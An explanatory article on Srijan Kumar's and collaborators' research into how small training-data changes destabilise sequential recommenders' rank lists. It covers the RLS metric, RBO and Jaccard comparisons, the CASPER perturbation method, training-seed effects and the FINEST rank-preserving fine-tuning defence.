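# Srijan Kumar's work on the adversarial robustness and stability of recommender systems

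## How to measure whether a recommender's lists are stable

Srijan Kumar is a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who studies harmful behaviour on online platforms and the reliability of the machine-learning models they run. Some of this work is on recommender systems, which select the products, songs, videos or articles each user sees. With the doctoral student Sejoon Oh and others, Kumar published a measure of how much a recommender's output changes when its training data change slightly (2022), a method for reducing that change (2024), and an attack that moves a product up the rankings by rewriting its description (2024).

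Kumar became a tenured associate professor in the School of Computational Science and Engineering in 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Honoring Faculty Promotions, Spring 2026*. On a Georgia Tech web page, Kumar describes the research programme as "AI for Security and Security for AI". The first half covers models that find fraudsters, fake reviews, misinformation and sockpuppets (extra accounts that one person runs under false names), and the second is about how far people can trust such models. Kumar complains that people use machine learning for high-stakes tasks without knowing how well it withstands "manipulation by smart adversaries" and "unintentional changes in data".

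People can alter a recommender's training data by accident or on purpose. *FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a shopper who clicks on the wrong item and a bot that produces a burst of interactions. In both cases, the platform trains its model on slightly different data than it otherwise would have.

### What a sequential recommender learns

The stability work deals with sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the ordered list of their past interactions. An interaction is a record of a user playing, visiting, editing or buying an item at a given time.

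Suppose a user has bought items A, B, C and D, in that order. Training turns this history into three exercises: predict B from A, predict C from A and B, and predict D from A, B and C. In each exercise the model outputs one number for every item in the catalogue, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss summed over all users u and all positions t:

L = Σ_u Σ_t CE( 1[S_(t+1)], Θ(S_1, …, S_t) )

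Here S_1, …, S_t are the user's first t items, Θ is the model, and 1[S_(t+1)] is a vector with a 1 for the item the user chose next and a 0 for every other item. CE is cross-entropy, which for this target equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct item. After training, the rank list is the whole catalogue sorted by the model's predicted probability that the user will choose each item next. The platform shows the user the top of this list.

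All users' histories train the same parameters, so one person's stray click can change another user's recommendations. If the model gives the right item a probability of 20 percent, the loss for that training example is the same however the model divides the remaining 80 percent among the other items. Other training examples constrain the order of those items indirectly, but the training objective doesn't specify one full ranking.

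### Why accuracy misses instability

The usual accuracy measures depend only on where a model ranks the item the user chose next. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by that rank over the test cases. Recall@10, with one right answer per case, is the share of cases in which that item is in the top ten. If two models both rank the right item fifth, both get a reciprocal rank of 0.2, even if the four items above it are entirely different. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy across a whole test set and still show most users different items.

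A common definition of robustness can also miss changes in the lists. In their survey *Robust Recommender System*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) call a system robust if its performance on test data changes by no more than a set tolerance under every change to the training data up to a given size. If performance means accuracy, a system can meet this definition even when every item in its lists is replaced.

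Two equally accurate lists may serve a user equally well, since a test set records only the item the user picked and some of the others might have suited them too. A recommender's lists should also change in response to new data. But the changes to the data considered here are tiny, at the extreme one interaction by one stranger, and it is hard to see what a model could learn from that to justify reordering everybody's list. Oh and colleagues worry that a routine retraining may arbitrarily change the recommendations for large groups of users, which they say could do real harm in healthcare, housing and finance.

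The idea came from work on classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. In 2020, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun described predictive multiplicity, in which several models built from one dataset are about equally accurate but give conflicting predictions for individual people. Ustun, of the University of California, San Diego, is also a co-author of both stability papers. In 2021, Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson described leave-one-out unfairness, the chance that one person's prediction flips depending on whether another person's record is in the training data. Flips are easy to count for loan decisions. But a recommender orders thousands of items, and almost any change to the data will alter that order somewhere, so a yes-or-no count would be useless and the measure has to record how much the order changes.

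### Rank List Sensitivity

Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, proposed one. The procedure starts by training a model Θ on the original data. The experimenter then makes a perturbation, a small change to the training data: deleting an interaction, inserting one, or giving one a different item. A second model, Θ′, starts from the same initial parameters and trains on the perturbed data. Both models then produce a rank list for each test case. (The code that the team released sets aside the last tenth of each user's interactions for testing, unless told otherwise.) Rank List Sensitivity, or RLS, is the average similarity between the paired lists:

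RLS = (1 / |X_test|) · Σ_X sim( R_Θ(X), R_Θ′(X) )

where X runs over the test cases, |X_test| is their number, R_Θ(X) is the list from the first model and R_Θ′(X) the list from the second.

Everything except the data has to stay fixed, including the training seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Otherwise the score would mix the effect of the perturbation with the effect of chance. Chance alone can rearrange the lists considerably, as Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* when they trained on identical data with two different seeds.

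The name "Rank List Sensitivity" (RLS) is confusing because the metric measures similarity. A value near 1 means that the perturbation barely changed the lists, so a high "sensitivity" indicates a stable model. In the 2024 paper, the same team kept the abbreviation but renamed the metric "Rank List Stability", which fits better.

An RLS value also measures a model's stability against only one perturbation. Zhang and colleagues' definition covers every perturbation up to a certain size, but checking that directly would mean retraining the model once for each. A model can score well when one interaction is deleted and badly when another is, so the result depends heavily on which interaction the experimenter picks. And because the score is an average, 0.8 could mean that every user's list changed a little, or that a fifth of the users got unrecognisable lists while the rest saw no change.

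### Two ways to compare a pair of lists

The formula leaves "sim" open, and Oh and colleagues fill it in two ways. The simpler is top-10 Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two top-10 lists share divided by the number that appear in either:

Jaccard(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity ignores order, and it falls faster than the share of items kept. Replacing one item in a list of ten lowers it to 9/11, or about 0.82, and replacing five lowers it to 1/3.

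Rank-Biased Overlap (RBO), which William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel introduced in 2010, does take order into account. It goes down both lists together. At each depth d it computes the agreement, meaning the share of the first d items that the two lists have in common, and it then adds up the agreements with weights that shrink as d grows:

RBO(A, B) = (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · |A[1:d] ∩ B[1:d]| / d

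A[1:d] is the first d items of A, the sum runs from depth 1 to the list's length N, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the weights shrink. Oh and colleagues give 0.9 as the recommended value of p. They prefer RBO to Kendall's tau, an older measure of rank correlation, because RBO puts more weight on the top of the list. Swapping the items in places 900 and 901, which users are unlikely to notice, changes Kendall's tau as much as swapping the top two.

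For example, the original model might recommend a, b, c, d, e, in that order, and the retrained model a, c, b, f, e. Items b and c have swapped places, and f has replaced d. The calculation below uses p = 0.9.

| Depth | Items in common | Agreement | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1/1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | a | 1/2 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 3 | a, b, c | 3/3 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 4 | a, b, c | 3/4 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
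| 5 | a, b, c, e | 4/5 | 0.066 | 0.052 |

The contributions add up to an RBO of 0.333. The Jaccard similarity of the two five-item lists is 4/6, or 0.67. If the user's real next choice was e, the reciprocal rank is 0.2 for both models, so an accuracy test would show no difference between them.

### The trouble with short lists

An RBO of 0.333 looks low for two lists that share four of their five items and have the same item on top. Betello and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome and Meta, who used RLS in their own experiments, identified the reason. Webber, Moffat and Zobel designed RBO for lists of indefinite length, so its weights add up to 1 only over infinitely many depths. Over the first k depths, they add up to 1 − p^k. With five places and p = 0.9, two identical lists would therefore score only 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.410.

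Their remedy, Finite RBO, rescales the score so that it runs from 0 to 1:

FRBO@k = (RBO@k − min) / (max − min)

The maximum is 1 − p^k. The minimum is 0 as long as k is no more than half the catalogue. Beyond that point the minimum rises above zero because the lists must share items (two lists of six drawn from a catalogue of ten share at least two). Real catalogues are usually far longer than the lists being compared, so one can drop the minimum and divide by 1 − p^k. In the example this gives 0.333 / 0.410 = 0.81, a much more sensible number for these two lists.

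RBO could already account for the unseen tail of the lists. The documentation of one RBO program, listed on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, treats the tail's weight as a "residual", a margin of uncertainty around the score. The program can also extrapolate a single value by assuming that the agreement at the last visible depth, here 4/5, continues all the way down. This gives 0.333 + 0.8 × 0.590 = 0.81, the same as Finite RBO to two decimal places (0.806 against 0.814). The objection therefore applies to RBO only when the sum is cut off without accounting for the tail.

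How much this matters for published scores depends almost entirely on the length of the lists. With p = 0.9, identical lists of ten items score 0.65. At twenty items, the cut-off that Betello and colleagues use, they score 0.88, which is still low enough to mislead. The maximum score is 0.995 at fifty items, and at 1,000 it is so close to 1 that a computer would print it as 1. Oh and colleagues define RBO over the entire catalogue, so the correction changes almost nothing for catalogues of 1,000 items or more.

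### What two random lists should score

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what score two unrelated lists would get. For RBO, that baseline depends on how the weights are spread over the list.

If two lists order the same N items at random, an item in the first d places of one has a d/N chance of being in the first d places of the other, so the expected agreement at depth d is d/N. This is nearly zero at the top of a long list, where RBO puts most of its weight. Summing the weighted agreement over all depths gives an expected score of about 1 / (N(1 − p)). For p = 0.9 this is 10/N, or 0.01 for a catalogue of 1,000 items. Raising p increases the expected score at first, but for a catalogue of this size it never exceeds about 0.30.

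Weighting every depth equally gives a much higher expected score. It is the average of d/N over all depths, which is (N + 1) / 2N, or slightly over one half. This version is called average overlap, and Betello and colleagues reject it, arguing that closer agreement further down the lists does not reliably raise the score.

The formula that Oh and colleagues give, with p at the recommended 0.9, is the top-heavy kind. The difference is not a technicality, because the two weightings can rank the same changes in opposite order. For a catalogue of 1,000 items the formulas give these expected values:

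| Pair of lists | RBO, p = 0.9 | Equal weights | Top-10 Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random orders | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Same first ten, random order below | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| First ten traded with last ten, rest unchanged | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

With equal weights, a user whose ten visible recommendations have all disappeared contributes 0.94, while a user who sees no change contributes 0.54. The range of scores is also narrower, since even a list and its exact reverse score about 0.31. A score of 0.75 would then be halfway between the scores for unrelated and identical lists, whereas at p = 0.9 it would mean that the upper part of the list was largely preserved. Top-10 Jaccard similarity is a safer guide to what users see because it has no p to set and ignores items below the top ten.

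## How changing one interaction alters everyone's recommendations

The 2022 paper that introduced RLS used it to test four recommenders on four datasets. The datasets record songs people played on LastFM, places they checked in on Foursquare, pages they edited on Wikipedia and communities they posted in on Reddit.

Two of the models, LSTM and LatentCross, are recurrent networks, which process a user's history one item at a time and update a memory of it at each step. LatentCross also uses context such as the time of the interaction. TiSASRec uses attention, a mechanism that weighs all the past items against each other, and accounts for the time gaps between them. JODIE, which Kumar published with Xikun Zhang and Jure Leskovec in 2019, keeps a profile of every user and every item and updates both whenever the two interact.

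Deleting one random interaction usually lowered RBO to between 0.75 and 0.95, while MRR changed by less than 0.001. Most of the drop in RBO must have come from other users' lists, because in a test set with a thousand users, the user who lost the interaction could lower the average by only about 0.001, even if their lists changed completely.

Oh and colleagues call this change drastic. It is surprising that a single interaction can cause it, but "drastic" is debatable at the upper end of the range. At p = 0.9, an unchanged top ten alone gives a score of about 0.86, so 0.95 probably means that most users would notice little, whereas at 0.75 many would see some different items.

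### How a small difference spreads

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the difference between the two models grows during training. Training adjusts the parameters after each batch of data, and the two runs are identical until they reach the batch with the deleted interaction. After that batch their parameters differ slightly, so the next batch changes them differently even if it contains the same data, and this continues through the rest of training.

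In the simplest form of training, each batch changes the parameters θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss on that batch. If the two runs differ by a small amount δ before a batch, then afterwards they differ by roughly

δ_new ≈ (I − ηH) · δ

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Where the loss curves gently upwards, this step shrinks the difference. Where the loss curves downwards, or so steeply upwards that the step overshoots, the difference grows. Neural networks usually have directions of both kinds, so growth is likely but not guaranteed, and how much of it there is will depend on the model and the data.

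The second explanation is that the training objective doesn't specify the order of the items the user didn't choose, and these are often nearly tied. If 999 of them share 80 percent of the probability, each gets 0.08 percent on average, and adjacent items differ by far less than that, so a tiny change in the parameters is enough to swap them. In *Robust Solutions for Ranking Variability in Recommender Systems*, Francomano, Siciliano and Silvestri give the same reason for the differences they found between models that start from different seeds.

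A large change in the recommendations requires both effects. The two runs' parameters have to grow apart during training, and the items' scores have to be close enough for that difference to reorder them.

### Choosing the interaction with the most descendants

Deleting a random interaction shows the effect of a typical accidental change. To look for worse cases, Oh and colleagues developed CASPER, which chooses the interaction whose change should disturb the recommendation lists most. Testing every interaction would require retraining the model once for each, so CASPER estimates the disruption from the data alone.

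CASPER first builds a graph in which each interaction is a node. From each node, one arrow leads to the same user's next interaction and another to the next interaction with the same item. The first arrow represents the influence of a user's history on later predictions. The second represents what the model learns about an item and then applies to the next person who chooses it. CASPER then counts the interactions it can reach from each node by following the arrows. This count is the node's cascading score, and CASPER perturbs the interaction with the highest score.

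The example below has five interactions in time order. Each interaction's score counts the interaction itself. Oh and colleagues exclude it in their 2024 paper, which lowers every score by one but doesn't affect the choice.

| Interaction | Arrows lead to | Can reach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: user 1, item A | 2 (same item), 3 (same user) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 2: user 2, item A | 4 (same user) | 2, 4, 5 | 3 |
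| 3: user 1, item B | none | 3 | 1 |
| 4: user 2, item C | 5 (same item) | 4, 5 | 2 |
| 5: user 3, item C | none | 5 | 1 |

CASPER would perturb the first interaction. User 3 never interacted with item A and shares no items with user 1, but a path still leads from user 1's first choice through user 2 to user 3.

The highest score always belongs to an interaction that is the first for both its user and its item. If an earlier interaction had an arrow to it, that earlier interaction could reach it and everything after it, and so would score at least one more. CASPER therefore tends to pick a very early interaction. In a large dataset where many people choose the same items, many early interactions can probably reach almost everything that comes later, so their scores will be close together. The count also treats all arrows as equally strong, although any one play should have very little effect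 on a song that thousands of people play.

The only thing CASPER needs to know about the model is its maximum sequence length, meaning how many items of a user's history it reads, which the released code sets to 50 by default. It doesn't need to see the model's parameters or outputs. An attacker would still need most of the interaction log to build the graph, and would find it hard to perturb the interaction CASPER chooses, because it may be years old and belong to someone else. The method is easier to justify as a stress test that a platform runs on its own data, and the team later used it that way when developing a fine-tuning method to make recommendation lists more stable.

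### Mixed results on Foursquare

Deleting a deliberately chosen interaction should do more damage than deleting a random one, and on Foursquare the size of the difference depended on the model. With LatentCross, RBO was 0.934 after a random deletion and 0.666 after CASPER's. With LSTM, it was 0.780 and 0.771, a difference small enough that another random deletion or another seed might remove it. With JODIE, a rival method for choosing the interaction lowered RBO to 0.719, while CASPER lowered it only to 0.790.

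These results make it hard to treat the cascading score as a general measure of influence. The graph comes from the data, so CASPER picks the same interaction for any two models that use the same maximum sequence length. Deleting that interaction can badly destabilize one model and affect another no more than a random deletion does. The JODIE result is especially hard to reconcile with that use of the score. JODIE passes information from user to item and from item to the next user at every interaction, as the graph's arrows represent, so one would expect CASPER to do best there.

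The LatentCross result still matters for judging how unstable a model can get, because testing only random deletions, which gave a score of 0.934, would have made the model look very stable. But the code that Oh and colleagues released covers only the LSTM, for which CASPER had almost no advantage on Foursquare, so researchers have to adapt it before they can check the LatentCross result.

CASPER can also insert an interaction or replace the item in an existing one. Oh and colleagues found that replacing an item with an unpopular one also disturbed the lists. A replacement takes an example away from one item and adds a misleading one to another. If the new item is unpopular, the model has few other examples of it to correct the mistake.

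Kumar and his coauthors acknowledge that CASPER is less suited to models that don't train on interactions in time order. If a program shuffles the data, a model may learn from a recent interaction before an old one, and the arrows no longer match the order of training. Repeated passes over the data cause a similar problem. The released code makes 50 passes by default, and from the second pass onwards the model has already learned from the latest interaction when it returns to the earliest, so the cascading score describes the first pass best.

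### Users with poor recommendations get the least stable ones

Oh and colleagues also found that CASPER's perturbation changed the recommendation lists more for users whose next item the model predicted badly than for those it predicted well for.

Near-ties in the scores would explain this. When a model can predict a user's preferences well, it scores a few items well above the rest, and a small change in the parameters leaves those items on top. When it can't, many items have similar scores and the top ten is close to arbitrary. If that is right, instability is partly a result of poor accuracy, and better predictions for these users might also make their lists more stable. Until those predictions improve, a platform could report a reassuring average RLS while the users it already serves worst get substantially different lists after each retraining.

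### Changing only the seed

All of these comparisons keep the training seed fixed. Betello and colleagues measured how much the lists change when only the seed differs. They trained two models, SASRec and GRU4Rec, on two MovieLens datasets of film ratings and two Foursquare datasets of check-ins. SASRec is an attention model like TiSASRec but without the time gaps, and GRU4Rec is a recurrent network. The table gives the Finite RBO of the top twenty recommendations and the relative difference in MRR between the two runs.

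| Dataset | SASRec: Finite RBO | SASRec: MRR difference | GRU4Rec: Finite RBO | GRU4Rec: MRR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.466 | 0.5% | 0.337 | 1.2% |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.549 | 0.5% | 0.311 | 3.5% |
| Foursquare New York | 0.398 | 0.0% | 0.110 | 0.6% |
| Foursquare Tokyo | 0.418 | 0.4% | 0.210 | 4.7% |

For GRU4Rec on Foursquare New York, the Jaccard similarity of the top-20 lists was 0.083, meaning they shared about three of their 20 items. Accuracy hardly differed. The overlap is probably low because the dataset has 38,333 places and only 227,428 check-ins, about six per place, so the model has little evidence for ranking most places above others. By comparison, MovieLens 1M has about 250 ratings per film.

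Francomano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study by Betello's team, repeated the test with SASRec on MovieLens 1M, using four seeds. Top-10 Jaccard similarity was between 0.498 and 0.508 for all six pairs of models, or nearly seven shared films out of ten, so the earlier result with two seeds was evidently not due to chance. Finite RBO over ten places averaged 0.542.

They then fixed some of the models' random starting values to find the source of the variation. Giving two models the same initial item embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each item) raised Finite RBO only to 0.547. Giving them the same starting values in the rest of the network raised it to 0.575. Most of the disagreement remained in both cases, so neither part of the network alone is responsible for it.

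Averaging the scores of two models helped more. Francomano and colleagues report a Finite RBO of 0.692 between averaged pairs, but most of these comparisons overstate the benefit because the two pairs share a trained model. In the one comparison of pairs with no model in common, Finite RBO was 0.673, still a clear improvement on 0.542, though the method requires training and serving two models instead of one. The improvement also suggests that much of the variation is random scatter around a ranking the models broadly agree on, since averaging would not remove a difference that every run shared.

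All these seed-only scores are below the 0.666 that LatentCross scored under CASPER, and far below the usual 0.75 to 0.95 for a random deletion. The comparison is loose because the models and data differ, and because Oh and colleagues score the whole catalogue while Betello's team scores twenty places. Even so, a new seed typically seems to change the lists more than losing one interaction does.

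### What a fixed seed can and can't show

With the seed fixed, an experimenter can attribute any change in the lists to the deletion. But this doesn't show that the deleted interaction carried any particular information. If training amplifies any small change, deleting a different interaction might alter the lists just as much, but in a different way. To distinguish an effect of the data from this sensitivity, an experimenter could train with and without the interaction using many seeds. An effect of the data would shift the lists the same way each time, while changes caused by the sensitivity would average out.

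Even with the same random seed, a program may shuffle 99,999 training examples into a completely different order than it would 100,000. If a model shuffles its data, deleting an interaction can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the seed. Replacing the item in an interaction avoids this problem because the number of examples stays the same.

The size of the seed effect changes what the 2022 results mean for a platform. If the platform retrains with a fresh seed each week, its users' lists already change considerably, and one stray click probably adds little detectable change. If it fixes the seed or continues training from the previous model, a single interaction may matter more. Researchers face the same problem when they compare models. In *Training seeds and model-selection stability in recommender-system evaluation*, Rodriguez, Lesota and Tommasel (2026) varied the seed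 while keeping the data split fixed, and found that results from one seed can overstate how stable an evaluation is. They recommend treating seeds as part of the test procedure.

### Early and late interactions

Betello's team also removed between one and ten interactions from the beginning, middle or end of every user's training history, to represent people who join a service late, take a break from it or leave. They kept the random seed fixed and always used the user's last item as the one to predict. They measured accuracy mainly with NDCG, which, like MRR, increases when the model ranks the right item higher, but falls more slowly as the item moves down the list.

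| Change | SASRec, MovieLens 1M: NDCG | Finite RBO | GRU4Rec, Foursquare New York: NDCG | Finite RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten removed | −0.07% | 0.399 | −0.94% | 0.105 |
| Middle ten removed | −0.73% | 0.385 | −0.44% | 0.110 |
| Last ten removed | −56.0% | 0.080 | −7.39% | 0.089 |

Across all the experiments, removing the latest items cut NDCG by up to 60 percent, while removing early or middle ones had no significant effect on accuracy. In the worst case shown here, recall fell by 15 percent, much less than NDCG, so the right film was often still in the top twenty but ranked much lower.

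CASPER tends to select early interactions. Betello and colleagues say their results contrast with the claim that changes at the start of a user's history disturb the lists more, but they add that the experiments differ. The difference is large, because Oh and colleagues change one interaction in the whole dataset, whereas taking ten from each of the 6,040 users in MovieLens 1M removes about 6 percent of the data. When those ten are the most recent, the model loses its best evidence of what people currently want, so its lists ought to change. A single early deletion removes almost no information, so any effect it has comes from the training that follows.

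The two studies also emphasise different outcomes. Betello's main finding about position concerns accuracy, which barely changed in any of Oh's experiments. Their results for the recommendation lists are easier to reconcile. Removing the first ten films left SASRec's accuracy unchanged but lowered Finite RBO to 0.399, compared with 0.549 for a change of seed alone, so early data can affect which items people see without affecting accuracy. A direct test of CASPER's focus on early interactions would compare deleting one early interaction with deleting one late interaction from the same dataset, many times and with several seeds.

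The GRU4Rec results show how such scores can be misread. Removing each user's first ten check-ins gave a Finite RBO of 0.105, but changing the seed on the full data had already given 0.110. A reader who saw only the first number would blame the missing data for differences that almost any two runs of this model would show. Even removing the last ten check-ins, which did hurt accuracy, lowered the score only to 0.089.

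### The same problem in drug discovery

Laboratory data can help show whether two different lists are equally good, which a recommender's test set can't. In *From Benchmarks to the Bench*, Qiu, Xu and Wang (2026) studied models that rank candidate molecules for a given protein, or candidate proteins for a given molecule, so that a laboratory can decide what to test. Like sequential recommenders, these models turn scores into a short list.

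The team trained one model with three random seeds, keeping the data, architecture and training objective the same. Average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks true pairs above false ones, was between 0.908 and 0.922. On a separate catalogue of 468 molecules and 469 proteins, two of these models shared an average of 2.2 of their top ten molecules and 1.9 of their top ten proteins. Random lists would share about 0.2. A laboratory with the budget for ten tests would therefore run mostly different experiments depending on the seed.

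Published measurements cover every pairing of 70 of the molecules with 65 kinases, a family of proteins. Qiu and colleagues used these measurements to count how many of each model's top five candidates were active. For a single protein or molecule, the count differed between seeds by about 0.3 to 0.6 on average, but no seed was clearly better over the whole panel. The models recommended different candidates with about the same overall success, although Qiu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the lists are equivalent.

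## Fine-tuning a recommender to keep its rankings

FINEST, short for "fine-tuning for stable recommendations", is meant to stop a platform from accidentally moving its users between two rankings that are about equally good, since the platform gains nothing from the change. It further trains an already trained recommender, with a penalty for departing from a saved set of rankings. Oh and colleagues published it in *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data* in 2024, after presenting a shorter version at a workshop in 2023.

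### What earlier defences protect

Most earlier defences for recommenders protect only the rank of the item the user chose next. Adversarial Poisoning Training (APT) fine-tunes a model on data that include fake user profiles. ACAE adds noise during fine-tuning in the direction that hurts the model's predictions most. Both methods train the model to predict the right item despite the disturbance. This helps preserve accuracy, but neither method trains the model to keep the other items at their original ranks.

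Oh and colleagues tested APT and ACAE on TiSASRec, one of the attention models from the 2022 study, using the LastFM music data. After random deletions, top-10 Jaccard similarity was 0.275 without any defence, 0.297 with APT and 0.294 with ACAE. These gains are tiny, though the comparison may be a little unfair to the two methods because they had to be adapted for sequential recommenders.

FINEST uses the trained model's own rankings as the whole lists to preserve, because the data contain only the item each user chose next.

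### The procedure

FINEST first has the trained model rank the catalogue for every training example and saves the rankings as reference lists. It then makes 50 passes through the training data. In each pass, it picks a random 1 percent of the interactions and either deletes each one, replaces its item or inserts a new interaction before it, with equal probability. Replacements and insertions always use the dataset's least popular item, because that had disrupted the lists most in the 2022 study. Drawing a new sample in each pass keeps the model from adjusting to one particular perturbation.

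The model trains on these altered data with the usual next-item loss L, plus a penalty weighted by a constant λ:

L_FINEST = L + λ · L_REG

For one training example, let i_1, i_2, … be the items in the order of the reference list, and s(i) the score that the model now gives to item i. The penalty is

L_REG = Σ_(k=1 to K−1) max( s(i_(k+1)) − s(i_k) + λ₁, 0 ) + Σ_(k=1 to K) max( s(i_(k+K)) − s(i_k) + λ₂, 0 )

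The sum with λ₁ keeps the top K items in order. It adds nothing if each item scores at least λ₁ more than the next one, and it grows as that gap shrinks or reverses. The sum with λ₂ is meant to keep the next K items below the top K. FINEST adds up the penalty over all examples it didn't perturb in that pass.

Suppose K is 2, both margins are 0.1, and the reference order is a, b, c, d. The model now gives these items scores of 2.0, 2.3, 1.5 and 2.25. Item b scores 0.3 above a, which adds 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 to the penalty. Item c is more than 0.1 below b, so it adds nothing. Item d is only 0.05 below b, which is 0.05 short of the margin, so it adds 0.05. The total penalty is 0.45.

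The margins probably do much to keep the rankings stable, because they push nearly tied items apart. If s is the raw score that the model converts into a probability, a gap of 0.1 makes each item about 10 percent more probable than the next, so it takes a larger disturbance to swap them.

The λ₂ sum is weaker than its purpose suggests, because it compares each of the next K items with only one of the top K. In the experiments K is 100, so the item in place 101 only has to stay below the item in first place. It could rise to second without penalty, and items 101 to 105 could take up to five of the top ten places in the same way. Such jumps are unlikely because fine-tuning starts from the model that produced the reference lists, but the formula doesn't prevent them. It also leaves out every item below place 200.

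### Results on LastFM

Oh and colleagues tested FINEST on LastFM, Foursquare and Reddit with the recommenders TiSASRec, LSTM and BERT4Rec. BERT4Rec is an attention model that learns by filling in hidden items in a user's history. They perturbed 0.1 percent of the training interactions, or about 1,200 on LastFM, and averaged three runs with different seeds. The table gives the LastFM results for random deletions and for deletions chosen by CASPER.

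| Model | Deletion | RBO before | RBO with FINEST | Jaccard before | Jaccard with FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiSASRec | Random | 0.753 | 0.921 | 0.275 | 0.659 |
| TiSASRec | CASPER | 0.694 | 0.873 | 0.200 | 0.519 |
| BERT4Rec | Random | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.316 | 0.482 |
| BERT4Rec | CASPER | 0.754 | 0.832 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| LSTM | Random | 0.769 | 0.904 | 0.269 | 0.590 |
| LSTM | CASPER | 0.700 | 0.787 | 0.172 | 0.335 |

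With FINEST, the two top-ten lists for TiSASRec under random deletion shared roughly eight items, up from roughly four, a much larger improvement than any rival method achieved. For LSTM under CASPER, the number of shared items rose from three to five, so half of what a user sees would still change. On Foursquare, the same model and attack gave a Jaccard similarity of only 0.217 even with FINEST, or between three and four shared items.

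The method also helped on a larger dataset from the games shop Steam, with 2.6 million users and 7.8 million interactions, where it raised BERT4Rec's RBO under random perturbations from 0.763 to 0.853. The run took 9.7 hours on a machine with five A100 graphics processors, and one on 10 million MovieLens ratings took 6.6 hours. These times would fit a weekly retraining schedule but not an hourly one.

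### The RBO scores look too high

The RBO and Jaccard columns are hard to reconcile if RBO uses the recommended p of 0.9. The clearest case is LSTM on Foursquare under CASPER before fine-tuning, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.114 and an RBO of 0.646. That Jaccard value means the two top tens shared about two items on average. At p = 0.9, the average RBO for such lists could reach at most about 0.66. That would require nearly every pair to have the same two items in the first two places, with the other eight items from each top ten directly below the top ten of the other list, which doesn't happen with real lists.

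The scores make much more sense if the calculation weighted all depths about equally. On that scale, TiSASRec's 0.753 is only halfway between the scores for unrelated and identical lists, and 0.921 is about 84 percent of the way. FINEST still helps, but without it the rankings are less stable than they appear from the score of 0.753. If Oh and colleagues calculated the 2022 scores in the same way, the lists in that study were also less stable than they appear.

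### Where the improvement comes from

To see which parts of FINEST matter, Oh and colleagues removed them one at a time, using BERT4Rec on LastFM with CASPER deletions.

| Version | RBO | Jaccard | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.754 | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| Perturbations without the penalty | 0.773 | 0.366 | 0.167 |
| Penalty without the perturbations | 0.812 | 0.435 | 0.163 |
| Full method without the λ₁ sum | 0.827 | 0.466 | 0.166 |
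| Full method without the λ₂ sum | 0.796 | 0.425 | 0.171 |
| Full method | 0.832 | 0.476 | 0.168 |

The penalty accounts for most of the gain in stability. The part that keeps other items below the top K matters more than the part that keeps the top K in order.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy slightly. On LastFM, MRR went from 0.154 to 0.164 for TiSASRec, from 0.158 to 0.168 for BERT4Rec and from 0.156 to 0.169 for LSTM, and Recall@10 rose by about 0.02 for each model. All three also improved on Foursquare, but only BERT4Rec's gain was statistically significant. Little of the improvement seems to come from steadier lists, because fine-tuning on perturbed data without the penalty raised BERT4Rec's MRR to 0.167. Removing the λ₂ sum gave the best accuracy, so holding the list in place may lower accuracy slightly, though the full method was still no less accurate than the original model.

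FINEST also narrowed the gap in stability between users with good and bad recommendations. The workshop version, *Stabilizing Recommendations by Rank-Preserving Fine-Tuning* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2023), reports that the relative difference fell from 143 to 62 percent.

Oh and colleagues also compared different perturbations, with more puzzling results. Without FINEST, BERT4Rec's RBO on LastFM was 0.75 or 0.76 for every deletion and insertion they tried, whether they chose the interactions at random, from early or late in users' histories, or with CASPER. When they replaced items instead, RBO was between 0.84 and 0.96. They suggest that a replacement disturbs the training sequences less. But deletions and insertions may also change how the program shuffles the training examples and which items it hides from the model. That would explain why it made almost no difference which interactions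 they deleted. If so, much of what FINEST suppresses here is the effect of chance, though suppressing it would still be worthwhile. One could check this by fine-tuning models that differ only in their random seed.

### Which lists does FINEST preserve?

Oh and colleagues aim to fine-tune the model trained on perturbed data until its lists match those of the original model, which implies that the reference lists come from the original model. But their algorithm has only one training set and one base model, and it takes the reference lists from that base model. If the recommender's owner has only perturbed data, the perturbation would already have altered the reference lists.

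This is unclear from the paper, but the results suggest that the reference lists were shared. Before fine-tuning, the two versions of TiSASRec had about four of their top ten items in common. If FINEST had trained each version to match its own earlier lists, they should still have had about four in common afterwards. A rise to eight is hard to explain unless both versions were trained to match the same lists. That would also make the rise less impressive, because two models that learn to copy the same lists will resemble each other.

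FINEST's usefulness to a platform depends on the quality of the lists the platform saved. If fake accounts had pushed a product into third place before the lists were saved, FINEST would help to keep it there, because the penalty applies to poisoned rankings too. Randomly altering 1 percent of the interactions wouldn't remove the fake ones, and the model would keep learning from them through the next-item loss. The platform would need reference lists from before the attack, so it would have to know when the attack began.

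Clean reference lists wouldn't necessarily stop someone from promoting a product either. The penalty ignores items ranked below 200th, so it does nothing to stop an item previously ranked 500th from rising to the top. Oh and colleagues measured how much the lists changed overall, so their results can't show whether FINEST would stop an attacker from promoting one item.

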